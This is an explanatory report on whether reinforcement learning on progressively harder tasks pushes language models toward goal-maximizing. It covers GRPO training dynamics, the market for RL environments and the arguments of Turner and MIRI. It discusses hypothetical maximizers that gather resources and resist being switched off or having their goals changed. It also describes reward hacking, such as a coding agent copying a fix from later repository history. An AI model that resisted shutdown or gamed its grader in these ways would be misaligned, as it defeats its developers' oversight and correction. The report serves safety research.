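# Do ever-harder training tasks push AI systems toward maximizing?

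## What is the argument, and why does reward alone not settle it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. The system attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after the model has learned to predict text. The model then practises on problems with answers that a program can check.

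A long-running worry in AI safety is that training on ever-harder tasks, pushed far enough, tends to produce maximizers. A maximizer predicts the results of several courses of action, chooses among them, and has a goal it can always advance further, so more money, computing power or time always looks worth having. Such a system would have reason to gather resources and to resist anyone who tried to switch it off or change its goal. In this report, the maximizer argument is the claim that training for high capability tends to produce such systems.

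Training scores behaviour, so if a bundle of learned habits earns the same reward as a system that plans, the reward gives no grounds for expecting the planner, let alone the maximizer. A few lines of algebra confirm this for a fixed set of training tasks. But developers look at the results and replace the tasks their models have mastered with harder ones, on which the old habits may no longer be good enough. Replacing tasks in this way might create the pressure toward maximizing that reward alone does not.

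### A coding agent with two ways to pass

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe a typical setup for training a coding agent, a language model that edits software on its own. The model receives a repository of code with a bug in it, a set of failing unit tests (short programs that check whether the code does what it should), an operating system and tools. When the model has finished, a grader runs the tests. A simulated setting of this kind, with its tasks and its grader, is called an RL environment. If the reward is 1 when every test passes and 0 when any fails, the expected reward on a task equals the pass rate, the share of attempts that the grader accepts.

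A model's policy is the rule by which it chooses what to do. It is encoded in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. When a test crashes because a variable is empty, the policy might add a check for the empty value because it has learned to associate that fix with this kind of error message. That is a heuristic, a response that works in familiar situations without comparing possible futures. Or the policy might take two or three candidate edits, predict how each would affect the rest of the program, and choose the one that fixes the crash and breaks nothing else. In that case it is a planner. The same network can use a heuristic on one attempt and plan on the next.

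Neither is a maximizer. The planner in the example has a bounded goal, so it has no reason to do more once the tests pass. A planner that valued passing tests without limit might write the same fix, then look for more repositories, more tests and more computers to run them on. Persistence is different from both planning and maximizing. A script that retries a failed download every ten seconds until someone stops it is very persistent, but it plans nothing. The maximizer argument needs a goal without limit, which is easy to confuse with skill at planning or with persistence.

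Two loops change the coding agent. The inner loop automatically repeats attempts, grades and weight updates on a given set of tasks. In the outer loop, people choose the tasks, graders and training methods, examine the resulting models, keep some and drop others, then choose again.

### The tie

Strip the agent down to one number. Let it plan with probability p and fall back on the heuristic otherwise, and let p depend on a single adjustable parameter θ through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which turns any number into a probability. Write R_planner for the expected reward when the agent plans and R_heuristic for the expected reward when it doesn't. Overall, the expected reward is

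J(θ) = p · R_planner + (1 − p) · R_heuristic.

Policy-gradient training, the family of methods at issue here, moves θ in whatever direction raises J. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the slope of J is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(R_planner − R_heuristic).

If both ways of working pass 98% of the time, the last bracket is 0.98 − 0.98 = 0, so the whole expression is 0 for any value of p. The model therefore gets no push to plan more or less often, whether it plans on 1% of attempts or 99%.

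This changes if the planner passes 60% of the time on the training tasks and the heuristic passes 20%, because the bracket then becomes 0.4. The slope is then 0.1 at p = 0.5, but only about 0.004 at p = 0.01. The gap in reward therefore determines the direction of change, while its speed depends largely on how often the model already plans. If a learner follows the slope at a constant rate, a model that starts out planning on one attempt in a thousand takes more than nine times as long to reach planning half the time as one that starts at one in a hundred.

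*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, uses a toy model with nearly the same mathematics to study when training should favour "reward-seeking" reasoning (explicit thought about how to score well) over local skills that suit one environment. The propensity is again a sigmoid, and the difference in expected reward is called the "skill gap". The post notes that the toy model resembles replicator dynamics, the equations biologists use for the spread of a fitter type. It also acknowledges the opposite limiting case, in which a model earns high reward from a memorised look-up table of good actions for every training environment and never represents reward.

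Policies are reward-equivalent if they earn the same expected reward on the training tasks, whatever goes on inside them. The planner and the heuristic are only two members of a class that may be very large. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sketches this class for a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a second model that judges its work. An agent that wants reward, or something causally close to it, earns as much reward as possible. An agent that wants some distant outcome, and performs well in training so that it will be deployed, does roughly as well. An "optimal kludge", the post's term for a patchwork of narrow drives with the right weights, also earns the maximum. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, states that all of these optimal patterns motivate the same behaviour.

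The one-parameter version leaves out the possibility that two strategies tie on average but differ on individual tasks. For example, the heuristic might lose its 2% on bugs in concurrent code, and the planner might lose its 2% on very long files. A network that can tell those cases apart would learn to plan on the concurrency bugs and use the heuristic on the long files, and it would beat 98%. The tie is exact only if the two strategies match on every task or the model can't tell the tasks apart. Near saturation, when a model passes nearly every task in a set, such switching can gain little anyway.

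### Eight passes out of eight

For a real language model, training estimates that slope from samples instead of computing it exactly. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, all divided by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the group's rewards. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

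If seven of eight attempts at the empty-variable bug pass and one fails, the average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so each pass has an advantage of +0.38 and the failure has −2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard convention of setting the advantage to zero in this case, so the group contributes no reward-driven update.

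*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the exact calculation. If k of the G attempts in a group pass, the update points from the failed attempts toward the successful ones, scaled by √(k(G − k))/G, which is the standard deviation of the group's pass/fail scores. For groups of eight, this multiplier is 0.5 at an even split, 0.33 at seven to one, and 0 when all attempts pass or all fail. A group with a multiplier of 0 is "silent", and a task with pass rate q produces one with probability q^G + (1 − q)^G. For groups of eight, 85% are silent at a pass rate of 98%, 43% at 90%, and under 1% at 50%. Larger groups are silent less often. With the 64 attempts per question that *DeepSeekMath* used, about 27% of groups would be silent at a 98% pass rate. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the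 silent share at 44% for groups of eight.

That share grows as training succeeds. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, reports that the proportion of prompts with perfect accuracy kept rising during the run, which left less useful data in each batch and made the updates noisier. The recipe therefore keeps sampling, and discards every group that is all right or all wrong, until the batch holds only mixed groups. When this step was added to the rest of the recipe, the model's score rose from 42 to 50 points on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. In effect, a small piece of the outer loop already runs inside the inner one, because the software drops mastered tasks from each batch without a human decision. But the filter can't write harder tasks, so it has no mixed groups left to find once the model has mastered the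 whole set.

A silent group carries no reward signal, whereas a tie can carry plenty of signal that doesn't favour planning over habit. If the planner and the heuristic both pass half the time, nearly every group of eight is mixed, so the model can learn a good deal about which fixes work, but on average it still gets no push toward planning.

Restoring the training signal in groups where all attempts pass or all fail does not break the tie between planned and habitual attempts. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) attributes the missing signal to subtracting the group average. It studies a cruder rule, +1 for every pass and −1 for every failure, which gives a full-strength signal even in those groups. But when planned and habitual attempts pass equally often, this rule reinforces each in proportion to how often it occurs. The expected slope on θ is twice the slope of J, so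 it is also zero.

In some versions of GRPO, including the original, a group of responses with identical rewards can still change the model. These versions have a KL penalty, a term that grows as the model drifts away from a frozen reference copy, though *DAPO* leaves it out. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that when the rewards are identical, this penalty is the only term that acts, even if every response in the group is unsafe. Training on a mastered task can therefore still pull the model back toward the reference copy.

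### What can break the tie on the same tasks

Harder tasks are one way to separate a planner from a heuristic. There are others, and some are already part of ordinary training.

Length penalties are the clearest example. *DAPO* does not penalize responses of up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments). Beyond that, the penalty rises linearly, reaching one point at 20,480 tokens. If planning takes more text than using a heuristic, and some of the plans exceed the limit, R_planner falls below R_heuristic and training pushes the model away from planning.

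A penalty of 0.01 points has little effect in the exact formula, but it can have a large effect under GRPO. Suppose all eight attempts pass and one loses 0.01 for length. GRPO divides each attempt's difference from the average by the standard deviation, so when the penalty is the only difference between attempts, its size cancels out. The seven short attempts get an advantage of +0.38 and the long one gets −2.65, exactly as if it had failed the tests. (*DAPO* avoids this because its filter discards all-correct groups whatever their length, and the variant called Dr. GRPO avoids it by skipping the division.) So on saturated tasks a trivial side condition can become the entire signal, and the usual side condition, length, probably discourages planning.

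Some methods deliberately create a training signal when every answer in a group gets the same reward. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several, including one that calculates advantages from entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was at each token. It isn't obvious whether this would favour plans or habits, and it may depend on which leaves the model more uncertain.

Strategies can also differ in "learnability", which *Physics of RL* defines as the rate at which training improves a skill. If two strategies have the same pass rate today but one is improving faster, it will pull ahead. Which strategy improves faster seems to be an open question. One commenter on the post suggests that explicit reasoning about reward might help a model find good strategies and carry lessons from one environment to another, but adds that context-specific drives might plausibly be more learnable.

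Memory also matters, because a look-up table needs room for every case. In the discussion beneath *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, an essay in favour of the maximizer argument, its author argues that if an environment is too varied for a full suite of heuristics to fit in the agent's bounded memory, training has to build something that generates new heuristics on the fly. More variety would be enough for that, even if the tasks got no harder. *Physics of RL* offers a related hypothesis, that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. It is hard to say how much memory constrains a network with billions of weights. *The behavioral selection model* lists both memory and speed as considerations. A general motivation may take fewer parameters than a long list of special ones, but context-specific heuristics are faster to run.

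Where reward doesn't push p in either direction, its value depends on its starting point and luck. It tends to stay near where it was when reinforcement learning began, a value set by the earlier training on text. According to the same post, current models still behave much like their pretrained versions in many respects, partly because they never happened to try some of the behaviours that reward would have favoured.

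When planning and the heuristic fail equally often, the slope is zero on average, but luck can still move θ in single updates. Suppose two of eight attempts used planning and exactly one attempt failed. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the update moves θ toward planning by 0.094 (times the learning rate) if the failure was a heuristic attempt, and away from planning by 0.283 if it was a planned one. With equal failure rates, the failure is three times as likely to be a heuristic attempt, so the two effects cancel in the long run. They may not cancel in a finite run, so θ drifts at random. This drift slows as p approaches 0 or 1, because a group in which every attempt used the same method offers no comparison between methods, so an early chance shift can persist. Geodesic's 2026 post *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a stronger form of this, rich-get-richer dynamics,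 in which the strategies a model explores first can determine which solution it ends up with.

A model may not stay a bundle of habits even if its tasks stay easy. When habits and maximizing earn equal reward, the outcome depends on length penalties, memory, the starting point and chance, which don't all favor the same result.

### Reward as a chisel

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known statement of the view behind the tie. Turner objected to describing trained systems as trying, by definition, to get reward. He wrote that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it strengthens the computations that led to it and can give rise to new ones. In his view, this doesn't automatically make the system think about reward, let alone want it.

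His example is a robot that collects rubbish while a person presses a button to reinforce it. Each press strengthens the processes in use at the time, such as recognising a piece of rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot may come to understand, correctly, that button presses change its own workings. It would still have no obvious reason to seize the button, because its motives so far are about rubbish. Pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses the button and leaves the rubbish on the floor.

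Turner concludes from this that trained agents will not come to value the reward signal intrinsically and above all else, and that reward isn't a utility function (a scale of how good outcomes are). He restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the training algorithm doesn't itself search through a model of the world. GRPO is one of these methods.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward also selects, equally strongly, for everything that goes along with reward in training. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Turner is responding to the objection that training should select for systems that want reward because it selects for systems that get it. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness, but humans mostly don't pursue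 it as such.

People dispute how widely the claim applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has since qualified his view. In a 2025 note on his own copy of the essay, he says he had not understood that a language model that read about reward during pretraining could already be thinking about it early in reinforcement learning. Training could then strengthen those thoughts.

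Showing that reward alone doesn't settle the question takes only a weaker claim than Turner's, that reward shapes a policy and need not become its goal. This weaker claim looks safe, but it doesn't establish whether the policy plans or whether its goal has a limit. A robot that wanted ever less rubbish in the world, at any cost, would be a maximizer, just like one that wanted its button pressed forever. Turner's essay rules out inferring "it maximizes reward" directly from "we trained it on reward", so anyone who still expects maximizers needs to identify some other pressure that would produce them.

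### The argument from the outer loop

The push toward maximizing may come from the people who choose the training tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about advanced AI, has made an argument of this sort, which has the following steps.

1. Once a model passes nearly every task in a set, that set stops teaching it.
2. Developers then replace the mastered tasks with harder ones.
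3. The heuristics that passed the old tasks fail on the harder ones.
4. Planners succeed on the harder tasks, so training makes planning more common.
5. Planners that succeed on hard enough tasks tend to be maximizers.

If all five hold, repeatedly replacing the tasks pushes AI systems toward maximizing, even though the reward on any one mastered set does not. In the formula, the outer loop acts on the bracketed term, R_planner − R_heuristic. Each time the inner loop reduces this difference to zero, someone replaces the tasks, which makes it positive again.

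Each premise is tested separately below, because they fail in different ways and the conclusion needs all of them. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a chance of about 33%.

Premise 1, that a model stops learning from tasks it has mastered, follows almost directly from the arithmetic of GRPO, subject to the exceptions above (a KL penalty, a length penalty, a different rule for advantages). Premise 2 is a claim about people and companies, and it has some support from Barber and Denain's interviewees, one of whom describes discarding tasks once the pass rate is high enough.

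When old heuristics fail on harder tasks, the inner loop can build new ones. A habit that passes 20% of the new tasks on the first day may pass 90% after a month of training, without the model learning much planning. *The behavioral selection model* argues that piecemeal drives do worse in new environments for which the model has no tailored drive, which supports premise 3. But the same post says it is highly plausible that developers use so few kinds of reward function that a patchwork of such drives is enough.

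The silent-group formula also complicates premise 4. Suppose the heuristic never passes the new tasks, the planner passes 40% of them, and the model plans on only 5% of its attempts. Its overall pass rate is then 2%, and about 85% of its groups of eight are silent, the same share as at a 98% pass rate. The planner is far better than the heuristic here, but training gets as little signal from these tasks as from tasks that are too easy. The outer loop can favour planners only through tasks the model already solves occasionally, so the model must already plan to some extent before harder tasks can select for planning.

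The argument depends most on premise 5. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* gives one case for it (a "wrapper-mind" is an agent whose whole cognition serves a single fixed goal). The essay argues that across diverse environments, an agent will sometimes start with scarce resources or poor odds, and that every missed chance to acquire something useful will sooner or later reduce its reward. Training would then instil a drive to take all such chances. A critic in the discussion replies that a smart enough agent with some other goal gets through selection just as well, so selection can't distinguish it from an agent that pursues reward.

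A planner that stops when the tests pass can also tie with one that would never stop, since both can submit the same code and collect the same reward. Harder tasks separate the two only if aiming for more than enough earns more reward on some of those tasks.

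## How do developers decide to make training tasks harder?

Developers who want a harder training task may want a longer task, more obscure knowledge or a stricter grader. A model has to improve in different ways to cope with each, and whether the task rewards it for doing more than enough depends on which they choose. Much of this work happens in private, between AI laboratories and the companies that sell them tasks. The fullest public account is still Barber and Denain's interviews from early 2026 with people at environment startups, newer laboratories and leading ones. Their sources are anonymous and several of them sell what they describe, so the figures are industry estimates rather than measurements.

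### One turn of the loop

Developers usually decide to make training tasks harder after seeing where models fail. Halluminate, a company that builds training environments for financial work, tested seven leading models on 88 tasks from the due diligence that precedes a company takeover. The best average score was 51%. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes one task, in which an agent had to mark up a contract document using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes while the terms of the deal kept changing. Across the benchmark, agents left out required changes, used the wrong method of analysis or relied on information that later messages had replaced. Halluminate builds training environments around failures like these.

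Some developers search for failures more systematically. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the data trade by the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, describes a team that divides its model's abilities into a tree, with twenty-odd basic skills and eighty or ninety fields of use. Researchers add data for one branch, then run an experiment to check whether that ability has changed.

Software can do most of the work of creating coding tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes SWE-rebench, a public pipeline that starts from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. A change becomes a task only if at least one test fails without it, all the failing tests pass with it, and it breaks nothing that worked before. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remain, fewer than one in twenty of the proposed changes.

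Training tasks based on office work take more human labour to build. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data company Mercor, describes the process for legal work in Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Lawyers from large firms write up a scenario from a real project, outline the files and messages that would surround it, then write questions and a rubric (a list of marking criteria). AI models help to fill in the files and messages. Foody argues that people must still write most tasks and rubrics, because a model can't reliably spot mistakes at the limit of its own ability. His company sells this labour, but his reasoning seems sound for work without a checkable answer.

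Developers need to test the grader before the model trains on it. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said the most important mark of quality is robustness against reward hacking, where a model collects the reward without doing the task. For example, a coding agent might copy the fix from a repository's later history. Mercor checks the grader by running the model ten times on a task, scoring every attempt, and having people and software compare the scores with the quality of the work.

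Developers next consider the pass rate, since training can't compare successes with failures on a task that the model always passes or always fails. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A rate of zero may mean that the task is impossible, unless a second person has solved it without seeing the answer. Foody's ideal is a task that the model fails on a single attempt but solves once or twice in 16. In *LiteResearcher* (2026), a method for training research agents, the model attempts every question eight times before each stage of training, and the software keeps only those with one to seven correct answers.

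How hard a developer can make a task therefore depends partly on how many attempts it will pay for. At a 2% pass rate, most groups of eight attempts contain no success, but most groups of 64 contain at least one. The larger laboratories can generate many attempts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a run that generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks on 10,500 processors. Reflection reports that capabilities were still rising with more computing power.

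### When a task has done its job

After training, developers measure the pass rates again and retire some of the tasks. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested that a developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. At that rate, 94% of groups of eight attempts still contain both passes and failures, so the model can still learn plenty from the task. The interviewee gave no reason for discarding it so early, but attempts cost money, and a developer with harder tasks available presumably prefers to spend it on those. If this practice is common, developers replace tasks well before the training signal disappears, and the outer loop runs faster than premise 1 of the argument requires.

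Developers don't have to retire easier tasks completely, either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, recommends moving up a difficulty level when success on the current one exceeds 70%, but keeping 10–20% of easier tasks so that the model doesn't forget how to do them. This keeps some pressure on the model to stay good at simple work.

How hard a task is depends on the model, so a task that one developer retires may still suit another. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that American vendors sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese laboratories, including environments that American laboratories have also bought. An environment loses value as models improve, so vendors have a reason to sell it to as many customers as they can before then. To keep selling to the same customer, a vendor needs new material. According to 硅星人,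 a supplier that has delivered material on one branch of law must cover a different branch in the next order.

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) automated this part of the outer loop. They wrote 400 environments that generate problems at any level of difficulty. In one, the model sorts a list of numbers, which gets longer as the level rises. Training starts at level zero. When the model gets at least 90% of problems right at the highest level in use, the software adds the next level. It drops the lowest level once the range grows too wide. There is no top level, so the difficulty keeps rising for as long as the model keeps reaching 90% and the computing budget lasts.

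Zeng and colleagues tried this on a small model that had already trained for over 20,000 processor-hours and was no longer improving much. Its average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the old training raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times the computing power. The new environments added variety as well as rising difficulty, so this comparison doesn't separate the two effects. But they also compared rising and fixed difficulty within the same environment, and with fixed difficulty the model either stopped learning early or learned slowly.

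Even in this system people made the choice that matters most here. They decided that a harder sorting problem is a longer one.

### Three tests that wore out

Developers use benchmarks to track progress. These are sets of test problems that they try to keep out of training. Benchmarks saturate too, recently within months.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch replaced them with 43 corrected problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (Epoch AI, 2026, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier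 saturated. Some of the rise over those 14 months may come from the corrections to the problems.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to the revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave two results from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the comparable figure. By that measure the test isn't saturated, but a rise of 62 points in under six months suggests it soon will be.

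SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs for coding agents to fix, stopped being useful for a different reason. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 after auditing 138 of the problems that models often failed. According to 硅星人, 59.4% of them had substantial faults. That makes at least 82 faulty tasks in the full set of 500, or 16%. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, by The Decoder, adds that the faulty tests rejected correct solutions and that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model can still pass such a task by producing the particular fix that the tests expect, which is easier if it has seen the problem before, so a higher score near the top of the scale might reflect memory as much as skill.

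### From a low score to a purchase order

When models score low on a new benchmark, raising that score often becomes a goal for training. Foody says that Mercor's customers want to be "at the frontier on a given leaderboard", and that the company works backward from that goal to how many tasks they need and the price. The customer buys new problems of the same type as the benchmark's, because training on the benchmark's own problems would ruin it as a measure.

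Foody's example used APEX Agents, a Mercor dataset of professional tasks with realistic files and apps. Training the open model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 of these tasks, using about $500,000 of computing power, raised its corporate law score from 4.7% to 26.6%. Mercor wrote both the training tasks and the test, so the improvement may partly reflect familiarity with Mercor's style. Foody also reports gains on GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations. Those gains would be better evidence that the skill transfers, but he is describing his own product.

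Software can now partly automate the work of turning failures into new tasks. *AutoGym* (2026) generates tasks from records of what went wrong. In its running example, agents kept choosing a purchasing policy about fill rates when they should have chosen one about on-time delivery, because both policies applied to the same group of goods. The system uses that mistake to guide the next batch of tasks. For a separate set aimed at reasoning about time, it proposed 100 tasks and kept 92.

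Developers add difficulty where a test has exposed a weakness that somebody cares about, rather than evenly. When models master the new tasks, someone writes another test.

### What laboratories pay

Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, though especially complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack might cost $300,000. An exclusive deal costs four or five times as much as a shared one. Foody later gave a wider range of $50 to $10,000 per task.

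Total spending is less certain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the investment firm Wing VC estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year across coding and computer-use vendors, and expected laboratory spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth would leave Anthropic's spending well below $1 billion. The two figures could both be right, since the first is a budget under discussion and the second covers only some suppliers. The news site ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments combined in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030.

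The vendors' revenue is firmer evidence. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's account of a Mercor financial document. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. This revenue includes payment for experts who mark answers, so it overstates the trade in environments alone. Foody said that certain laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month, and mentioned $2,000 as a price that customers pay for legal tasks. At that price, 50,000 tasks would cost $100 million a month, about as much as Mercor's average monthly revenue in that half-year. Either orders of that size must be exceptional, or most of the tasks in them must cost much less.

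Investors expect the demand to last. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that Mercor's valuation has doubled since October 2025. Palazzolo, in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, reports a $750 million valuation for Fleet, which sells copies of apps such as Salesforce and Excel. But buyers have become choosier. According to 硅星人, they now test how much a vendor's data improves a model, and they blacklist suppliers whose data is very poor.

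These sums are still small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026, and an estimate of $2,400 of computing per task during training. At those prices, a developer has good reason to avoid wasting attempts on tasks that are too easy.

### Six ways to be harder

Jerry Wu, Halluminate's chief executive, told Shao that the complexity of the company's environments has to double roughly every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models. That would be a 2.8- to 4-fold increase each year, but complexity has no unit here. Wu's examples are longer sequences of actions, harder reasoning and more files, which needn't increase together, so it is better to consider each kind of difficulty separately.

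The simplest way to make a task harder is to add steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists office tasks in order of difficulty. The easiest is reading the latest email from Bob, which takes one or two steps in one app. In the hardest, the agent prepares a weekly report from spreadsheets and emails, makes slides and shares them, which takes 10 to 30 steps in three or more apps. People usually measure the length of long tasks in the hours a skilled person would need. Foody says that developers mostly haven't trained agents on anything over ten hours, and that tasks of 100 or even 1,000 hours come next.

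A task can also be hard because it is unlike anything the model has practised on. This difficulty fades quickly, because the task becomes familiar after the model has trained on a few thousand similar ones. Developers who want tasks to stay unfamiliar have to keep widening the range of environments. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, training on more environments consistently improved performance on 50 environments the model had never seen.

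Requiring rarer knowledge can make a task harder without adding steps. A model that has never seen an obscure shipping law will fail a question about it, but one that has learned the law may answer in a single step. Mercor's lawyers and doctors supply a good deal of this knowledge, often in tasks that also require longer work.

Developers can also keep the task the same and grade it more strictly. 硅星人 reports that experts break some tasks into 40 or 50 criteria, occasionally more than a hundred. If a model meets each criterion 97% of the time, independently of the others, and must meet all of them to pass, it passes 51% of the time with 22 criteria and 5% of the time with 100. Many graders give partial credit, which reduces this effect.

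Live opponents can raise the difficulty without anyone writing new tasks. Foody mentions cybersecurity, where one agent attacks a system and another defends it. If both learn, each faces a harder problem as the other improves. He also wants simulated coworkers whose reactions an agent would have to handle. They would make the environment less predictable, even if they weren't competing with the agent.

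Finally, some scores have no ceiling. Among the environments that the company Prime Intellect has offered to pay for, Barber and Denain list "nanoGPT speedrunning", in which the aim is to train a small language model as fast as possible. A faster run always scores better, within the limits of physics and the grader's scale. This differs from a curriculum that has no top level. In Zeng and colleagues' sorting environment, the lists can keep getting longer, but each list has one correct order, and a model that has produced it can't score any higher on that list. The distinction matters for the maximizer argument because such a curriculum requires more and more ability but never rewards a model for continuing a task after it has the right answer.

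### What buyers choose, and why

Kourabi and Patel report that coding environments are still in greatest demand. Barber and Denain describe office work, such as expense reports, spreadsheets and customer records, as a major growth area, and their interviewees also saw growing interest in longer tasks. One environment founder said that laboratories "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and that office work is both.

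Value to customers determines much of the order in which developers take on new fields. OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations from the largest sectors of the American economy, and 硅星人 describes OpenAI and Anthropic working through finance, law, cybersecurity and science roughly in order of economic value. Mathematics problems are easy to produce and check but have less value to customers. One founder told Barber and Denain that they transfer less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought that demand for them might be shrinking.

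The difficulty of grading also limits how long tasks can be. A short coding task comes with tests, but a month of legal work may need an expert to decide what counts as a good result. Foody says a task that takes ten hours of expert time at $150 an hour costs $1,500. If the time needed to write and check a task grew in proportion to its length, a 100-hour task would cost $15,000, already above his highest current price, and a 1,000-hour task would cost $150,000. Laboratories could pay that for a few tasks, but probably not for 50,000 a month. They therefore have a strong reason to generate long tasks with software, or to choose goals that a program can score however long the work takes.

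So in the visible market, laboratories mostly buy longer tasks, expert knowledge and more detailed grading, and nearly all the examples there have a point at which the work is finished. Open-ended scores look rare, but they may be more common than they look, because laboratories build some environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities secret and partly because they know certain fields better than any vendor. Barber and Denain give the example of AI research, where making a model train faster or score higher is an ordinary goal with no natural end.

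## Why would harder tasks favour planners over heuristics?

Take the coding agent from the earlier example, which passed 98% of its tasks whether it planned or used a heuristic, and give it harder bugs. Suppose planning now passes 40% of the time and the heuristic 5%, and the model plans on one attempt in ten, so that p = 0.1. The slope becomes

dJ/dθ = 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.0315.

Training now makes planning more common. Neither the model nor the learning algorithm has changed. The developer broke the tie by choosing different tasks.

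If the new tasks are so hard that both methods score zero, the bracket is zero and the slope vanishes again. The slope also depends on the share of tasks that are hard. If a tenth are hard and the two methods still tie on the rest, the slope falls to 0.00315, and the same shift toward planning takes about ten times as long. Discarding groups with identical rewards, as in *DAPO*, partly offsets this reduction. The model passes 8.5% of its attempts on the hard bugs, so about half of its groups of eight contain both passes and failures, compared with 15% on the easy bugs. After filtering, hard bugs therefore make up about 27% of the remaining groups instead of 10%.

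Training improves the heuristic as well as planning. Out of 1,000 attempts at hard bugs, the model plans on 100 and passes 40 of them. It uses the heuristic on the other 900 and passes 45. Training strengthens whatever steps led to a success, and more than half of the successes come from the heuristic. The model still shifts toward planning, because a planned attempt is eight times as likely to pass. But if the heuristic improves fast enough, it will pass as often as planning does before planning has become common.

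These pass rates are invented. Whether real tasks produce such a gap depends on what makes them hard, and people who expect planners to outperform heuristics give several reasons.

### Search as a response to variety

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) asks when training would produce a planner, meaning a model that searches internally through possible actions or plans and picks those that score well on some objective. The paper starts from the idea that any given level of performance takes a minimum amount of selection, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of options left. Training can do this selection in advance by tuning the model's heuristics, or the model can do it by searching when it faces a task. In tic-tac-toe, a few fixed rules give perfect play, so search adds nothing. Chess has far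 too many positions for a few rules to do the same, and the best programs at the time searched through possible continuations.

They put the trade-off into a toy model. An environment contains N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend. Building a model that can do x bits of search costs f(x) of them, and training spreads the rest across the N kinds as tuned habits. Each kind of task then benefits from

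(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. The x isn't divided by N, because the model can search afresh on every task. An extra bit of search is therefore worth building as long as it costs less than N bits.

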